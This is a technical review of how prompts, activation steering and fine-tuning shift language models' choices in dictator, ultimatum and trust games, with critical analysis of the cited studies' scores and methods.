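For all four preferences, stating the rule worked better than naming the trait. The difference was largest for social welfare, at 0.31, and smallest for competitiveness, at about 0.10. One plausible reason is that "competitive" comes close to implying its rule, whereas a "social-welfare-oriented person" might care most about the poorer player or about fairness, rather than the sum of the payoffs.

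Wang and colleagues report average gains over the unsteered model of 271.5% for the trait prompts and 459.5% for the rule prompts. These percentages are large mostly because the unsteered model scored close to zero on difference aversion and social welfare, so even a modest gain there is several hundred percent. In score points, the average gains are 0.28 and 0.49.

Naming self-interest in the prompt barely changed the score, which went from 0.557 to 0.547, with standard errors of 0.040 and 0.034. The label may have added little information because the unsteered model already favoured its own payoff more than anything else. The score could still rise, though, since the rule prompt raised it to 0.680 and one of the activation methods in the same paper raised it to 0.880. The rule prompt's gain is less certain than it appears because the standard errors treat all 1,200 answers as independent,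 when they are five samples from each of 240 questions.

Another possibility is that "self-interested person" pushed the model towards something else, such as getting ahead of its partner. Checking this would require all four scores under each prompt, but the paper gives only the score for the targeted preference.

### How much waste the equality prompts produced

Llama3 8B's difference-aversion scores are high enough to show that it sometimes chose a smaller payoff gap even though this left at least one player worse off and neither better off, assuming that Wang and colleagues score the grid as Leng and Yuan do. One option has a smaller gap in 184 of the 240 settings. In 64 of those, choosing it has this effect, as in Berk23.

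Consider a player who always chooses the smaller gap except in those 64 settings, where they refuse to waste money. They follow the gap rule 120 times and go against it 64 times. Because difference aversion is uncorrelated with the other three rules on this grid, their score is:

(120 − 64) / 184 ≈ 0.30

Llama3 8B scored 0.522 when the prompt only described it as equality-minded. Even if it followed the gap rule in all 120 of the other settings, it would need to take the wasteful option at least about 31% of the time in the remaining 64 to reach that score. To reach its score of 0.798 with the rule prompt, it would need to take that option at least about 71% of the time.

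A small Llama model, told explicitly to minimise the gap, usually did so even though this wasted money. That makes it more likely that Llama-3-70B had trouble with the word "fairness" in Berk23, though the evidence is indirect, since the models, the payoffs and the rest of the prompts differ too. The small model's behaviour also means that a high difference-aversion score is not a sign of human-like fairness. The player in the example refuses to burn money and scores only 0.30, so a researcher who picked the prompt with the highest score would choose a player who burns money instead.

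The rule prompts fall short of the near-perfect adherence that Horton and colleagues found. A score of 0.68 means choosing the option the rule favours about 84% of the time when the other rules favour neither option. Llama3 8B is smaller than any model known to have been used in Horton and colleagues' experiment, except perhaps the closed ones. "Prioritize" is also a weaker instruction than "only care about", since someone can prioritise their own payoff and still give weight to other things. Neither study varies the model and the wording separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap.

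### What older models got wrong

An earlier experiment shows the kinds of errors a model makes when it can't follow its instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave four preferences to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003 again), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompts combined traits with rules. For self-interest, for instance, they told the model that it had a stronger preference for its own interest and should maximise its own income. The other prompts asked for equality, the largest joint income (common interest), and the largest income for the other player (altruism). In Charness and Rabin's formula, this altruism is ρ = σ = 1, the extreme corner of the social-welfare range, where only the other player's payoff counts.

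Each preference had one allocation that suited it best, and the model chose between that allocation and each of the other three. With the model's payoff first, the allocations were $300 each for equality, $400 and $300 for common interest, $500 and $100 for self-interest, and $100 and $500 for altruism. (The paper's description of the set-up swaps the last two, but GPT-4's perfect scores on both suggest that the mistake is in the text, not in the experiment.) Fan and colleagues ran each choice ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gives 30 answers for each preference and model.

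| Preference | GPT-3 correct | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-interest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Common interest | 40% | 97% | 97% |
| Altruism | 3% | 80% | 100% |

When prompted to be altruistic, GPT-3 chose correctly in 1 of 30 trials. Random choice would have been correct in about 15, so the errors were not random. In each of the other 29 trials, GPT-3 chose the option with the higher payoff for itself, as if it had been prompted to be self-interested.

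Fan and colleagues looked at individual explanations the models gave for choosing between the altruism and common-interest allocations. GPT-3 mixed up the numbers, while GPT-3.5 treated a larger joint income as necessarily meaning a larger income for the recipient. The researchers conclude that models struggle with preferences that are uncommon among people, and suggest describing such preferences more explicitly. The later results from Wang and colleagues fit that advice.

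Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. The equality option always had two identical numbers, so a model could pick it without calculating anything, and self-interest needed only a comparison of two payoffs. Common interest required two additions before the comparison. GPT-4 had almost closed the gap by 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. When a very small model fails to follow the prompt, however, poor arithmetic may still be the cause.

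### Does following the rule show a preference?

A sceptic can object that a few lines of code would pass these tests. Given two allocations and the instruction to maximise the total, a script adds up the payoffs and picks the larger sum, and nobody would say that it cares about social welfare. A language model that does the same has shown that it can read the allocations, follow an instruction and do the arithmetic. The errors that Fan and colleagues found are failures of exactly those abilities. Wang and colleagues have a similar worry about their own rule prompts. They call them an "artificial upper bound" and not a valid steering method, because the prompt gives away the criteria by which they score the answers. (On self-interest it isn't even an upper bound, given the 0.880 from editing activations.)

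The results with personas strengthen this objection. One sentence was enough to make GPT-4o maximise its own payoff, and a different sentence was enough to make it maximise the total payoff. If each result revealed a preference, the model would have several incompatible ones. It seems more accurate to say that the model strongly tends to follow its prompt, and that the experiment measures this tendency.

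Horton and colleagues raise a related complaint, common among economists, that someone who programs simulated agents and then reports their behaviour is "both judge and jury". They reply that a prompt influences what a model does but doesn't fully determine it, as Berk23 and the tie in Berk26 illustrate. They also compare personas to a standard practice in experiments with people, in which the experimenter hands a participant a card that sets their cost of producing a widget at 15 tokens. The experimenter wants to see what happens in a market where people have such costs, and doesn't claim to have discovered them.

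For that purpose, the researcher wants the model to obey the rule. An explicit goal also requires the model to know less about people, and the researcher can check it in simple games before trying complicated ones. Horton and colleagues give the example of a driver who has no complete map of a city but can still get around by obeying traffic rules and responding to what is in front of them. They then combine their personas in calibrated proportions to predict human choices in other games, but they accept that better predictions would not prove that people are mixtures of these types.

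This reply works for simulation, but it doesn't answer the objection to claims about the model's own preferences. A company that wants to know how a model will divide resources when nobody has told it what to value learns almost nothing from a rule prompt. Trait prompts are slightly more informative because no short script can turn "equality-minded" into a choice between payoffs, so the answers show what the model associates with the word. But the model could understand the description without sharing the outlook described.

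### Biographies and personality profiles

Most people don't pursue a single goal, so researchers who want realistic subjects often describe a person and leave out the rule. This avoids giving away the answer, but researchers can't calculate what a 30-year-old teacher should do in Barc2. They therefore can't measure adherence and have to compare the model's choices with those of similar people.

The results so far are mixed at best. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) built personas from 21 indicators of economic behaviour. With these personas, models came closer to human results in a one-shot ultimatum game, but mainly as the responder, who accepts or rejects an offer. Differences remained for the proposer, who decides how much to offer and whose role is most like a dictator's. The paper suggests that the indicators leave out relevant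 traits, such as the "Big Five" personality dimensions.

Adding arbitrary detail seems to help even less. Horton and colleagues cite 2025 work by Manning and Horton in which giving models hobbies or favourite television shows did little to improve their match with people in Charness and Rabin's games, while personas based on social preferences did. Horton and colleagues also warn about demographic instructions such as "respond as a 30-year-old male". To follow one accurately, a model has to have learned how age and sex affect choices in that particular game, and if it hasn't, it may produce a caricature.

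Ma (2024), in *Can machines think like humans?*, studied personas in dictator games and found that assigning a model a human-like identity does not produce human-like giving. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou et al., 2024) describes an auction experiment with a similar result. Models with distinct assigned preferences competed for water, and human judges gave them low and widely varying scores for how well they stayed in character. These scores are a looser measure than payoffs, since judges may disagree about what a character would do.

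A profile can also shift giving in the expected direction for the wrong reason. For example, a model might give $30 by default and $50 when told that it is a nurse. The increase might reflect how nurses behave, a stereotype of nurses as kind, or the effect of adding any biography. Comparing the result with an unsteered baseline can't separate these explanations. The researcher would also need to run the model with an unrelated profile of similar length and have data on what nurses actually give.

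## Steering by changing activations

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, persona prompts that encouraged altruism shifted the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in a consistent direction. The shift was larger in the games where those prompts drew more altruistic answers. Activation steering produces a similar shift without the prompt. The researcher computes the direction beforehand and adds it to the model's activations while the model reads a plain description of the game. Because the model has no instruction to obey, this avoids the main objection to rule prompts. The direction itself usually comes from prompts, though.

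The method changes the model's internal activations, so outside researchers can use it on open models such as Llama and Qwen, but not on the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Building a steering vector

Llama-3.1-8B represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. Ma (2025) explains in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* that each of the model's 32 layers takes this list as input and adds adjustments to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers mostly add to what is already there, a change made at one layer carries through to the last, where the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

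The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write two sets of texts that differ in the preference and in as little else as possible, such as answers from a generous character and answers from a selfish one.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations at a given layer.
3. Average the activations within each set and subtract the selfish average from the generous one. The result is the steering vector.
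4. Choose the layers, or the parts of layers, where the vector will go.
5. Give the model the game without a persona, and add the vector, multiplied by a strength, to its activations while it answers.

In symbols, with h for the model's activations at the chosen layer:

v = mean(h on generous texts) − mean(h on selfish texts)

h′ = h + αv

The strength coefficient α sets how far the activations move and in which direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on generous texts and (1, 2) on selfish ones. The steering vector, their difference, would be (2, −1). If the activations are (1, 1) when the model reads a dictator game, a strength of 1 moves them to (3, 0) and a strength of −1 moves them to (−1, 2). A strength of 3 moves them to (7, −2), far from both averages and possibly from anything the model produces on ordinary text.

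Ma explains why the effect should be predictable. For a small push, the amount given changes by roughly α times a fixed number, which depends on how sensitive the output is to movement along v. This is a straight-line approximation to a complicated curve, so it may not hold when α is large.

Steering strengths from different studies are not comparable. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a strength of 1 adds the full average difference in activations between altruistic and self-interested answers. Wang and colleagues scale the vector to length one and multiply it by the standard deviation of the activations, so a strength of 2 means two standard deviations. Ma tries strengths from −30 to 30 but applies them to only one component of the original vector.

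The texts need checking too, because a model told to be selfish may still write a kind answer. For *Persona Vectors in Games*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and Qwen answered them under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. GPT-4.1-mini then rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The vector uses only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50.

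Researchers choose the location partly by trial. The altruism vector goes into layer 20 of Qwen's 28 because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues work with attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Llama3 8B has about a thousand. For each head, they train a simple classifier to predict from its activations which set a text came from. Many heads do no better than chance, so they steer only the 32, 64 or 96 most accurate. High accuracy shows that a head carries information about the preference, but it takes a test in the game to show whether the model uses that information when it divides money.

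### IDEEA: choosing a direction for each input

Wang and colleagues doubt that a single steering vector suits every input, because the activations for one concept often form several separate groups. Their method, IDEEA, builds a small set of directions for each head and picks one as the model runs.

IDEEA first sorts the positive and negative activations separately into the same number of clusters, between two and six, and finds the centre of each cluster. It then pairs each negative cluster with a positive one, and the line from one centre to the other becomes a steering direction. It tries every way of pairing the clusters, at most 720, and keeps the one whose directions are closest to parallel.

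Suppose the negative centres are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the positive centres are (3, 1) and (2, 4). Pairing them in that order gives the directions (3, 1) and (2, 0), which point almost the same way. Swapping the positive centres gives (2, 4) and (3, −3), which point in very different directions, so IDEEA rejects that pairing. With clusters of equal size, the ordinary method would use the average direction, (2.5, 0.5), for every input.

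Wang and colleagues test two rules for choosing between the directions. The "nearest-cluster" rule finds the centre closest to the current activation and uses the direction attached to it. The "min-perp" rule uses the direction closest to the line of the current activation, to preserve as much of the activation's original meaning as possible. Steering an early layer changes what later layers receive, so the later clusters may no longer fit, and neither rule adjusts for this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure it.

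*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with small trained additions to the matrices that control attention. These additions stay the same after training, but their effect on the activations depends on the text. The resulting shifts agreed with ordinary mean-difference vectors more closely for some concepts than for others. A single direction may therefore suit some concepts much better than others, although low agreement with one vector doesn't rule out that another would work.

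### Contrast texts from everyday life

IDEEA's vectors come from answers to open-ended scenarios, none of which is a dictator game. Wang and colleagues wrote ten scenarios for each preference. In one, the model finds a wallet containing cash and an ID. In another, it shares a pizza with one bigger slice, and in a third, it decides whether to lend good notes to classmates competing for the same scholarship. Llama3 8B answered each scenario ten times as a character with the preference and ten times as an opposite character, which produced 200 answers per preference.

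If a vector from these answers changes how the model divides game points, it must carry something more general than a habit of picking certain numbers. This makes the design more informative than one that builds and tests a vector on the same game. The cost is that nobody can say exactly which preference the vector represents, and much depends on the choice of opposite:

| Preference | Opposite character |
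|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Cooperative, values mutual success |
| Difference aversion | Accepts inequality that comes from merit or effort, or that raises efficiency |
| Self-interest | Altruistic, helps others even at a personal cost |
| Social welfare | Individualistic, puts personal autonomy first |

The social-welfare vector points away from individualism. In most of its scenarios, the model must decide whether to give something up for others, such as an afternoon to move a friend's furniture. A character who always makes the sacrifice might be maximising the total, but might equally be altruistic or dutiful. No scenario offers a choice between a larger total and a more equal split, which would separate social welfare from difference aversion.

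The vectors also share a weakness with the rule prompts. Wang and colleagues object that the rule prompts reveal the scoring criteria, but the character descriptions behind the vectors nearly do too. The self-interested character is "motivated to maximize your own payoff", which closely matches the rule prompt's instruction to "prioritize maximizing your own payoff". The steered model doesn't see the character description during the game, which is a real difference, but that description helped produce the texts behind the vectors.

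### Scores for all four preferences

Wang and colleagues compared IDEEA with four other methods on Llama3 8B, using Leng and Yuan's 240 settings. Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds one mean-difference vector at each selected attention head. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one such vector to the residual stream at a single layer. The SAE method, explained below in the discussion of altruism, strengthens one ready-made feature from a sparse autoencoder. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) instead keeps the components of the activations that vary with the positive examples and removes those that vary with the negative ones.

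Each score is again the regression weight for the targeted preference. The last column is calculated from the other scores.

| Method | Competitiveness | Difference aversion | Self-interest | Social welfare | Average gain (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.256 | 0.085 | 0.557 | 0.086 | | |
| ITI | 0.404 | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.461 | 268.9 | 0.265 |
| CAA | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.880 | 0.387 | 204.9 | 0.265 |
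| SAE | 0.300 | 0.188 | 0.447 | 0.225 | 70.4 | 0.044 |
| SEA | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.737 | 0.194 | 58.7 | 0.110 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.735 | 0.440 | 261.8 | 0.294 |
| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | 0.445 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.527 | 292.1 | 0.302 |

The headline result is a 292% average gain for nearest-cluster. Difference aversion and social welfare account for 92% of that average because their baselines were near zero, which also explains most of the size of the gains from prompts. Difference aversion rose from 0.085 to 0.561 (560%) and social welfare from 0.086 to 0.527 (513%), while competitiveness gained 74% and self-interest 18%.

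Percentages also distort the comparison between methods. ITI appears well ahead of CAA, at 269% to 205%, but their average gains in points are identical. CAA did best on self-interest, where the baseline was high, so even a large improvement adds little in percentage terms. It scored 0.880 there, well above either version of IDEEA, even though CAA is much simpler. On difference aversion, ITI and nearest-cluster are practically tied. IDEEA has the highest scores on competitiveness and social welfare, but each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could explain its leads over ITI of 0.053 and 0.066.

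The difference-aversion scores also imply a lot of waste. By the same calculation as for the prompts, a score of 0.561 means the model took the wasteful option, which narrows the gap without making anyone better off, at least 37% of the time when it was available. The vector, built from questions about pizza slices and bonuses, evidently made Llama3 8B destroy money to make payoffs more equal.

Wang and colleagues don't report how each vector affected the other three scores. This omission matters more for vectors than for prompts because the contrast texts define the preferences loosely. A vector that contrasts competition with cooperation may well change self-interest and social welfare too.

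### Tuning and scoring on the same answers

Wang and colleagues tuned and scored the methods on the same 1,200 responses, so part of each method's gain may come from choosing settings that happened to work well on those responses. For nearest-cluster, they list three numbers of heads, three strengths and five numbers of clusters, which makes 45 combinations. ITI has nine combinations, and CAA has 128 because it can be applied at any of 32 layers with four strengths.

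If every combination worked equally well and scores differed only through random error of about 0.03, this effect would make the best of 45 combinations beat the best of nine by about 0.02 on average. That is too little to explain the gains over the unsteered model, but it is about half of nearest-cluster's average lead of 0.037 over ITI.

Wang and colleagues state that they couldn't hold out test data because the five repetitions of each setting differ only in their random seed. But the grid contains 120 pairs of allocations, each in two orders, so a researcher could tune on 60 pairs and test on the other 60, keeping both orders of a pair together. This would make the scores noisier, but it would test whether the chosen strength works on payoffs that weren't used to choose it.

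On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wang and colleagues did separate tuning from scoring. Averaged over six models, the min-perp version of IDEEA improved the score by 34%, compared with 17% for SEA, the best of the other methods. So choosing a direction for each input probably does help on some tasks. But SEA had the lowest average percentage gain in the dictator game, so a method's success on one task doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

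Collecting the activations needed to build the vectors takes about five minutes on a graphics processor for a model of this size, whereas each attempt at fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes. Testing all the combinations takes most of the time, and fine-tuned models need the same tests.

### Swapping features between a generous and a selfish prompt

A steering vector combines everything that differs between two sets of texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate these differences. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as sadness or dividing things in half, and a researcher can change one feature while leaving the rest alone.

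Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used SAEs to look for the features behind giving in Llama-3.1-8B. Their two prompts tell the model that it is a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker with $100 to divide, and differ only in that word. The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. With neither word it gave 46.4%, so "selfish" accounts for about nine-tenths of the difference. "Generous" could raise giving only slightly because the model already gave close to half.

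To find the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one, layer by layer, and measured how strongly the difference pointed along each feature. They repeated this with eight variations, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced "generous" with "prosocial" and "selfish" with "egoistic", or reworded the task. They kept a feature only if it ranked among the strongest in its layer every time and always pointed the same way. Of these, they took the top 2,048, about 0.024% of all the features in the SAEs. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

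Zhang and colleagues then sorted these features by the kinds of question that activate them. One group of 328 was relatively more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and another group of 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. They call the groups "System 2" and "System 1", after a theory of deliberate and intuitive thinking in people, but caution that the labels only describe when the features are active.

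In the main test, the model reads the generous prompt, but the researchers replace the values of selected features with those they recorded under the selfish prompt. If these features affect the decision, the model should give less even though the prompt hasn't changed.

| Features set to their selfish values | Fall in giving under the generous prompt |
|---|---|
| Linked to deliberative tasks | 10.3 points |
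| Linked to quick judgements | 1.0 point |
| Random selection from the unclassified features | 0.6 points |

The deliberative features therefore account for more than a third of the 27-point difference between the prompts. Any interference might change the answer, so the random group serves as a control, and swapping it had hardly any effect. The reverse swap, from the generous prompt into the selfish one, raised giving in a similar pattern. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because the wording and the model's parameters stayed the same.

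It is less clear that these features represent concern for the other player. The model answers with a number, and many of the features make particular numbers more likely. Zhang and colleagues classify a feature as "self-interested" if the ten tokens it promotes most include words such as "zero", "0", "low" or "tiny", and as "fairness" if they include "half", "50" or "40". A feature that promotes "50" will raise giving from a low level even if it has nothing to do with fairness. Such a feature would also tend to be active on mathematics problems, which could explain why the deliberative group had the larger effect.

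To check whether steering affects numbers in general, Zhang and colleagues steered the model on three short puzzles, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The answers barely changed, which rules out a crude shift in all numbers. However, none of the correct answers is zero or 50.

A more direct check would be to ask the model how much it keeps. In all nine prompt pairs, the number in the answer is the amount for the other player, so a push towards selfishness can't be told apart from a push towards small numbers. If the answer were instead the amount the model keeps, a push towards selfishness should make the number larger.

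Zhang and colleagues also combined the 655 features in the two groups into a steering vector. For each layer, they multiplied every feature's direction by the difference in its value between the two prompts and added the results. They applied the vector under the neutral prompt at strengths of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Positive strengths moved the answers towards an even split and negative strengths moved them towards zero. The effect was larger at ±3 than at ±1. The vector also shifted choices in several other games.

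### When the push is too strong

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, steering with the altruism vector raised the amount Qwen gave from $15 of $100 to as much as $55 at a strength of 3. Negative steering lowered giving only slightly down to a strength of −2, and stronger negative steering made the model give more.

The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line in activation space. If so, moving away from altruism need not lead to selfishness. Qwen's activations offer some support, because they were largely similar whether the prompt encouraged self-interest or had no persona. But the paper also notes that the model may have been self-interested to begin with.

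Differences in the baseline may explain much of the asymmetry. Qwen started at $15, so giving could rise by $85 but fall by only $15. Llama started at 46.4%, and the selfish word had a large effect on it while the generous word had almost none. If an even split is Llama's practical ceiling, the large effect in both models was in the direction with more room to move. A low baseline could also produce the reversal. If strong steering makes some answers nearly arbitrary, most of those amounts will be above $15, and the average will rise even though the model has become no more generous. The distribution of answers would help test this by showing whether every answer rose a little or a few rose a lot.

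The text of the answers also deteriorated at high positive and negative strengths. Repeated answers became less varied, the language became grandiose, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Sometimes its stated reasoning didn't match the amount it chose. The paper tests strengths from −5 to 5 but concentrates on those between −3 and 3 because of this deterioration. The reversal begins within that range, so steering may not work as intended even at strengths that produce readable text.

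The model's language can even move in the opposite direction from its choices. At a strength of −3, Qwen used the word "utility" an average of 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering, so it sounded more like a self-interested player even though its giving had already started to rise again. A researcher who judged the steering by the explanations would conclude that it was working and miss the rise in giving.

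Payoffs are therefore the better measure of success, and text is more useful as a warning sign. Anyone steering through activations should test a range of strengths, report the number of unusable answers at each, and read a sample of the explanations. On the 240-setting grid, Leng and Yuan record an answer that picks neither option as zero, which pulls the scores towards zero and could make an incoherent model look like one with weak preferences.

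### Vectors for gender, age and framing

Ma used the same tools to study factors that might affect giving, rather than the preferences themselves. Ma had Llama-3.1-8B play a dictator game and randomly varied the persona's gender and age, whether the instructions allowed the dictator to take money as well as give it, and whether the players would meet afterwards. Only 571 of the 1,000 answers passed a check on whether the model could work out the final payoffs. In those answers, the model gave either nothing (35%) or half (65%).

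Because everything else varied at random, subtracting the average activations for male personas from those for female personas gives a vector that, on average, represents gender alone. Ma then removed any overlap with the vectors for the other variables. This step is useful for social preferences too, because a vector for competitiveness is likely to overlap with one for self-interest.

Ma also built a decision vector, d, by subtracting the model's average activations when it gave nothing from its average activations when it gave $10. The vector for the give-or-take instructions pointed in almost the same direction as d. The gender vector was moderately aligned with d, but its effect along that direction was tiny. This matches the model's choices, where the instructions had a large effect and gender had no statistically significant one.

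The steering results are much harder to interpret. Ma tried 61 strengths at each of 31 layers and ran 1,000 games with each of the 1,891 combinations. For each combination, Ma used a regression to measure how much more likely female personas were than male ones to give something. This gender gap was statistically significant for 320 combinations. In 315 of those, female personas were more likely to give, including many where Ma had steered away from "female". Steering strength was almost unrelated to the size of the gap, with a correlation below 0.05 in absolute value. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

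The design suggests a simpler explanation. Ma didn't add the gender vector v itself, but only its projection onto the decision vector:

projection of v onto d = (v · d / d · d) × d

The part in brackets is a single number, so the result is a multiple of d whatever v represents. Adding it pushes the model towards giving $10 or towards giving nothing. The push is equal for male and female personas, so there is little reason to expect it to change the gap between them.

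Chance can account for most of what Ma found. In the unsteered games, the regression coefficient for female personas was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that were the true value and steering had no effect on it, about 20% of repeated runs would produce a significant positive coefficient and about 0.1% a significant negative one. Ma found 16.7% and 0.3%. Chance could also explain why the number of answers that passed the payoff check varied between runs. Its standard deviation was 15.3, compared with the 15.4 expected if every answer had the same probability of passing. The average number rose to 615, from 571 in the single unsteered run, so adding the vector may have had some general effect, but that effect doesn't seem to have depended on the layer or the strength.

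Ma suggests that researchers can choose a combination of layer and strength to get the gender effect they want. With 1,891 combinations, some will produce almost any modest effect by chance. Researchers should rerun the chosen combination with new random seeds before relying on it.

### Abrupt prompts and gradual vectors

A possible advantage of activation steering is finer control. A strength can take any value, whereas a small change of wording can have no effect or a huge one. The clearest demonstration comes from a lottery. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. (Tokens here are the game's currency.)

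Without steering, the model began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Giving it a persona described as "barely" risky did not change this. With a "slightly" risky persona, it gambled for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, at most half of the guaranteed amount it could have taken instead. Strengthening two SAE features related to risk lowered the threshold to around 75 tokens, and strengthening them further lowered it to 65 to 70.

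This contrast may not extend to social preferences. In an ultimatum game, where the model decided whether to accept offers out of 100 tokens, Fan, Murugan and colleagues showed it six worked examples and varied how many of them showed an offer being accepted. The lowest offer the model would accept moved gradually, from roughly 10 to 40 tokens. The same kind of prompt had almost no effect in the lottery. So whether a prompt can change behavior gradually depends on the task and the type of prompt, and a single adjective gives only coarse control.

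Their measure of altruism in that game is also questionable. To build a steering direction, they trained a classifier on the model's activations, labelling accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". But a self-interested player also accepts any offer above zero, because rejecting it pays nothing. In Charness and Rabin's formula without reciprocity, a player offered 20 out of 100 values accepting at 20 + 60σ and rejecting at zero, so it accepts unless σ is below −⅓. Acceptance therefore shows that the player doesn't strongly resent being behind, but not whether it is altruistic or self-interested. A dictator game with suitable payoffs can distinguish the two.

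In dictator games, average giving seems to change gradually with steering strength, both in Qwen between strengths 0 and 3 and in Llama under Zhang and colleagues' vector, but individual decisions may not. Ma's Llama gave either nothing or half, so an average of 25% could mean that half the answers were even splits and the other half gave nothing. Increasing the strength might then change how often the model splits evenly without ever making it give a quarter. Charness and Rabin's formula also predicts a jump from giving nothing to giving half, at ρ = ½, when the sum is fixed. To test whether a vector gradually changes the weight on the other player's payoff, a researcher would need choices where the preferred option switches at different values of ρ, such as a series in which giving up 100 adds 150, 200, 300 or 400 to the other player's payoff.

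## Steering by training

Training stores a preference in the model's parameters, or weights, so researchers can test it with a prompt that contains only the rules of the game.

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers show the model many games with the answers that a player with the target preference would give, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the games, and researchers score its choices with a formula and adjust the weights to make high-scoring choices more likely. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to score choices, so researchers do not have to work out the right answers in advance as they do for supervised fine-tuning.

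### Turning a utility function into examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o towards self-interest and, separately, towards a form of Kantian morality. They tested it on three games that economists had already run with 112 people:

- **Sequential prisoner's dilemma:** The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this and does the same. Mutual cooperation pays each player R and mutual defection pays each P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, with T > R > P > S.
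- **Trust game:** The first player can invest money, which grows. The second player then gives some back or keeps it all.
- **Ultimatum game:** The first player has only two possible offers, an equal split and an unequal one.

A player is equally likely to have either role, and chooses a strategy for both. The utility function that scores a strategy has four parts:

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected partner + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

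All four quantities are averages over the possible outcomes. Lu and colleagues call α envy, β guilt, and the weight κ (kappa) Kantian morality. This last weight is how much a player cares about what they would earn if the other player acted the same way. In a dictator game where κ is zero, β equals Charness and Rabin's ρ, and α equals −σ.

The self-interested target sets κ, α and β to zero. The Kantian target sets κ to 0.5 and keeps α and β at zero. Both assume a partner who behaves like the human average, cooperating 33% of the time as first mover and, as second mover, 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection.

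One training example has R = 81, T = 90, S = 34 and P = 38. The correct answer for a self-interested player is to cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover. Cooperating first earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average, compared with 43.72 for defecting. A second mover earns more by defecting whether the first mover cooperated (90 instead of 81) or defected (38 instead of 34). A Kantian player also returns cooperation as second mover. This earns slightly less on average with a human-like partner (49.7 instead of 51.2), but would earn more if the partner used the same strategy (81 instead of 62). Weighting the two cases equally gives 65.3 for returning cooperation and 56.6 for defecting.

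Lu and colleagues generated 400 such examples for each target, all from the prisoner's dilemma and each with different payoffs. Each example contains a description of the player's goal, the game, the calculation and the answer. In 80% of them, the target's best strategy differs from what an altruist or an inequity-averse player would choose, so that the examples don't teach one of those preferences by accident.

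None of the examples is a dictator game, but the formula implies what a Kantian should do in one. Suppose the dictator can give up c so that the other player gains b. Each player is the dictator half the time, so giving costs c/2 on average. If the other player did the same, the Kantian would also receive b/2 on average, and the formula gives this gain a weight of κ. Giving is therefore worthwhile when κb is greater than c. At κ = 0.5, the other player must gain more than twice what the dictator loses, which matches ρ = σ = ⅓ in Charness and Rabin's formula. Those values are in the social-welfare range, but this player would keep all of a fixed $100, because the other player would gain only one dollar for each dollar given up.

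### GPT-4o before and after

Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions of 18 games, with six sets of payoffs for each type of game. The test prompt has no persona but tells the model to make the choice that maximises its points. The table gives the percentage making each choice. The persona columns show untrained GPT-4o instructed either to be self-interested or to weigh what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

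| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interest persona | Self-interest training | Kantian persona | Kantian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 66 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Dilemma: return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invest | 44 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: give back | 33 | 95 | 97 | 55 | 99 | 88 |
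| Ultimatum: offer equal split | 51 | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum: accept unequal split | 91 | 92 | 95 | 56 | 52 | 49 |

The second row shows the clearest success. Once the first player has cooperated, the second player's choice is close to that in a dictator game, for example between 45 points each and 90 for itself with 10 for the first player. GPT-4o cooperated in return almost every time, even with the self-interest persona, but never did so after self-interest training.

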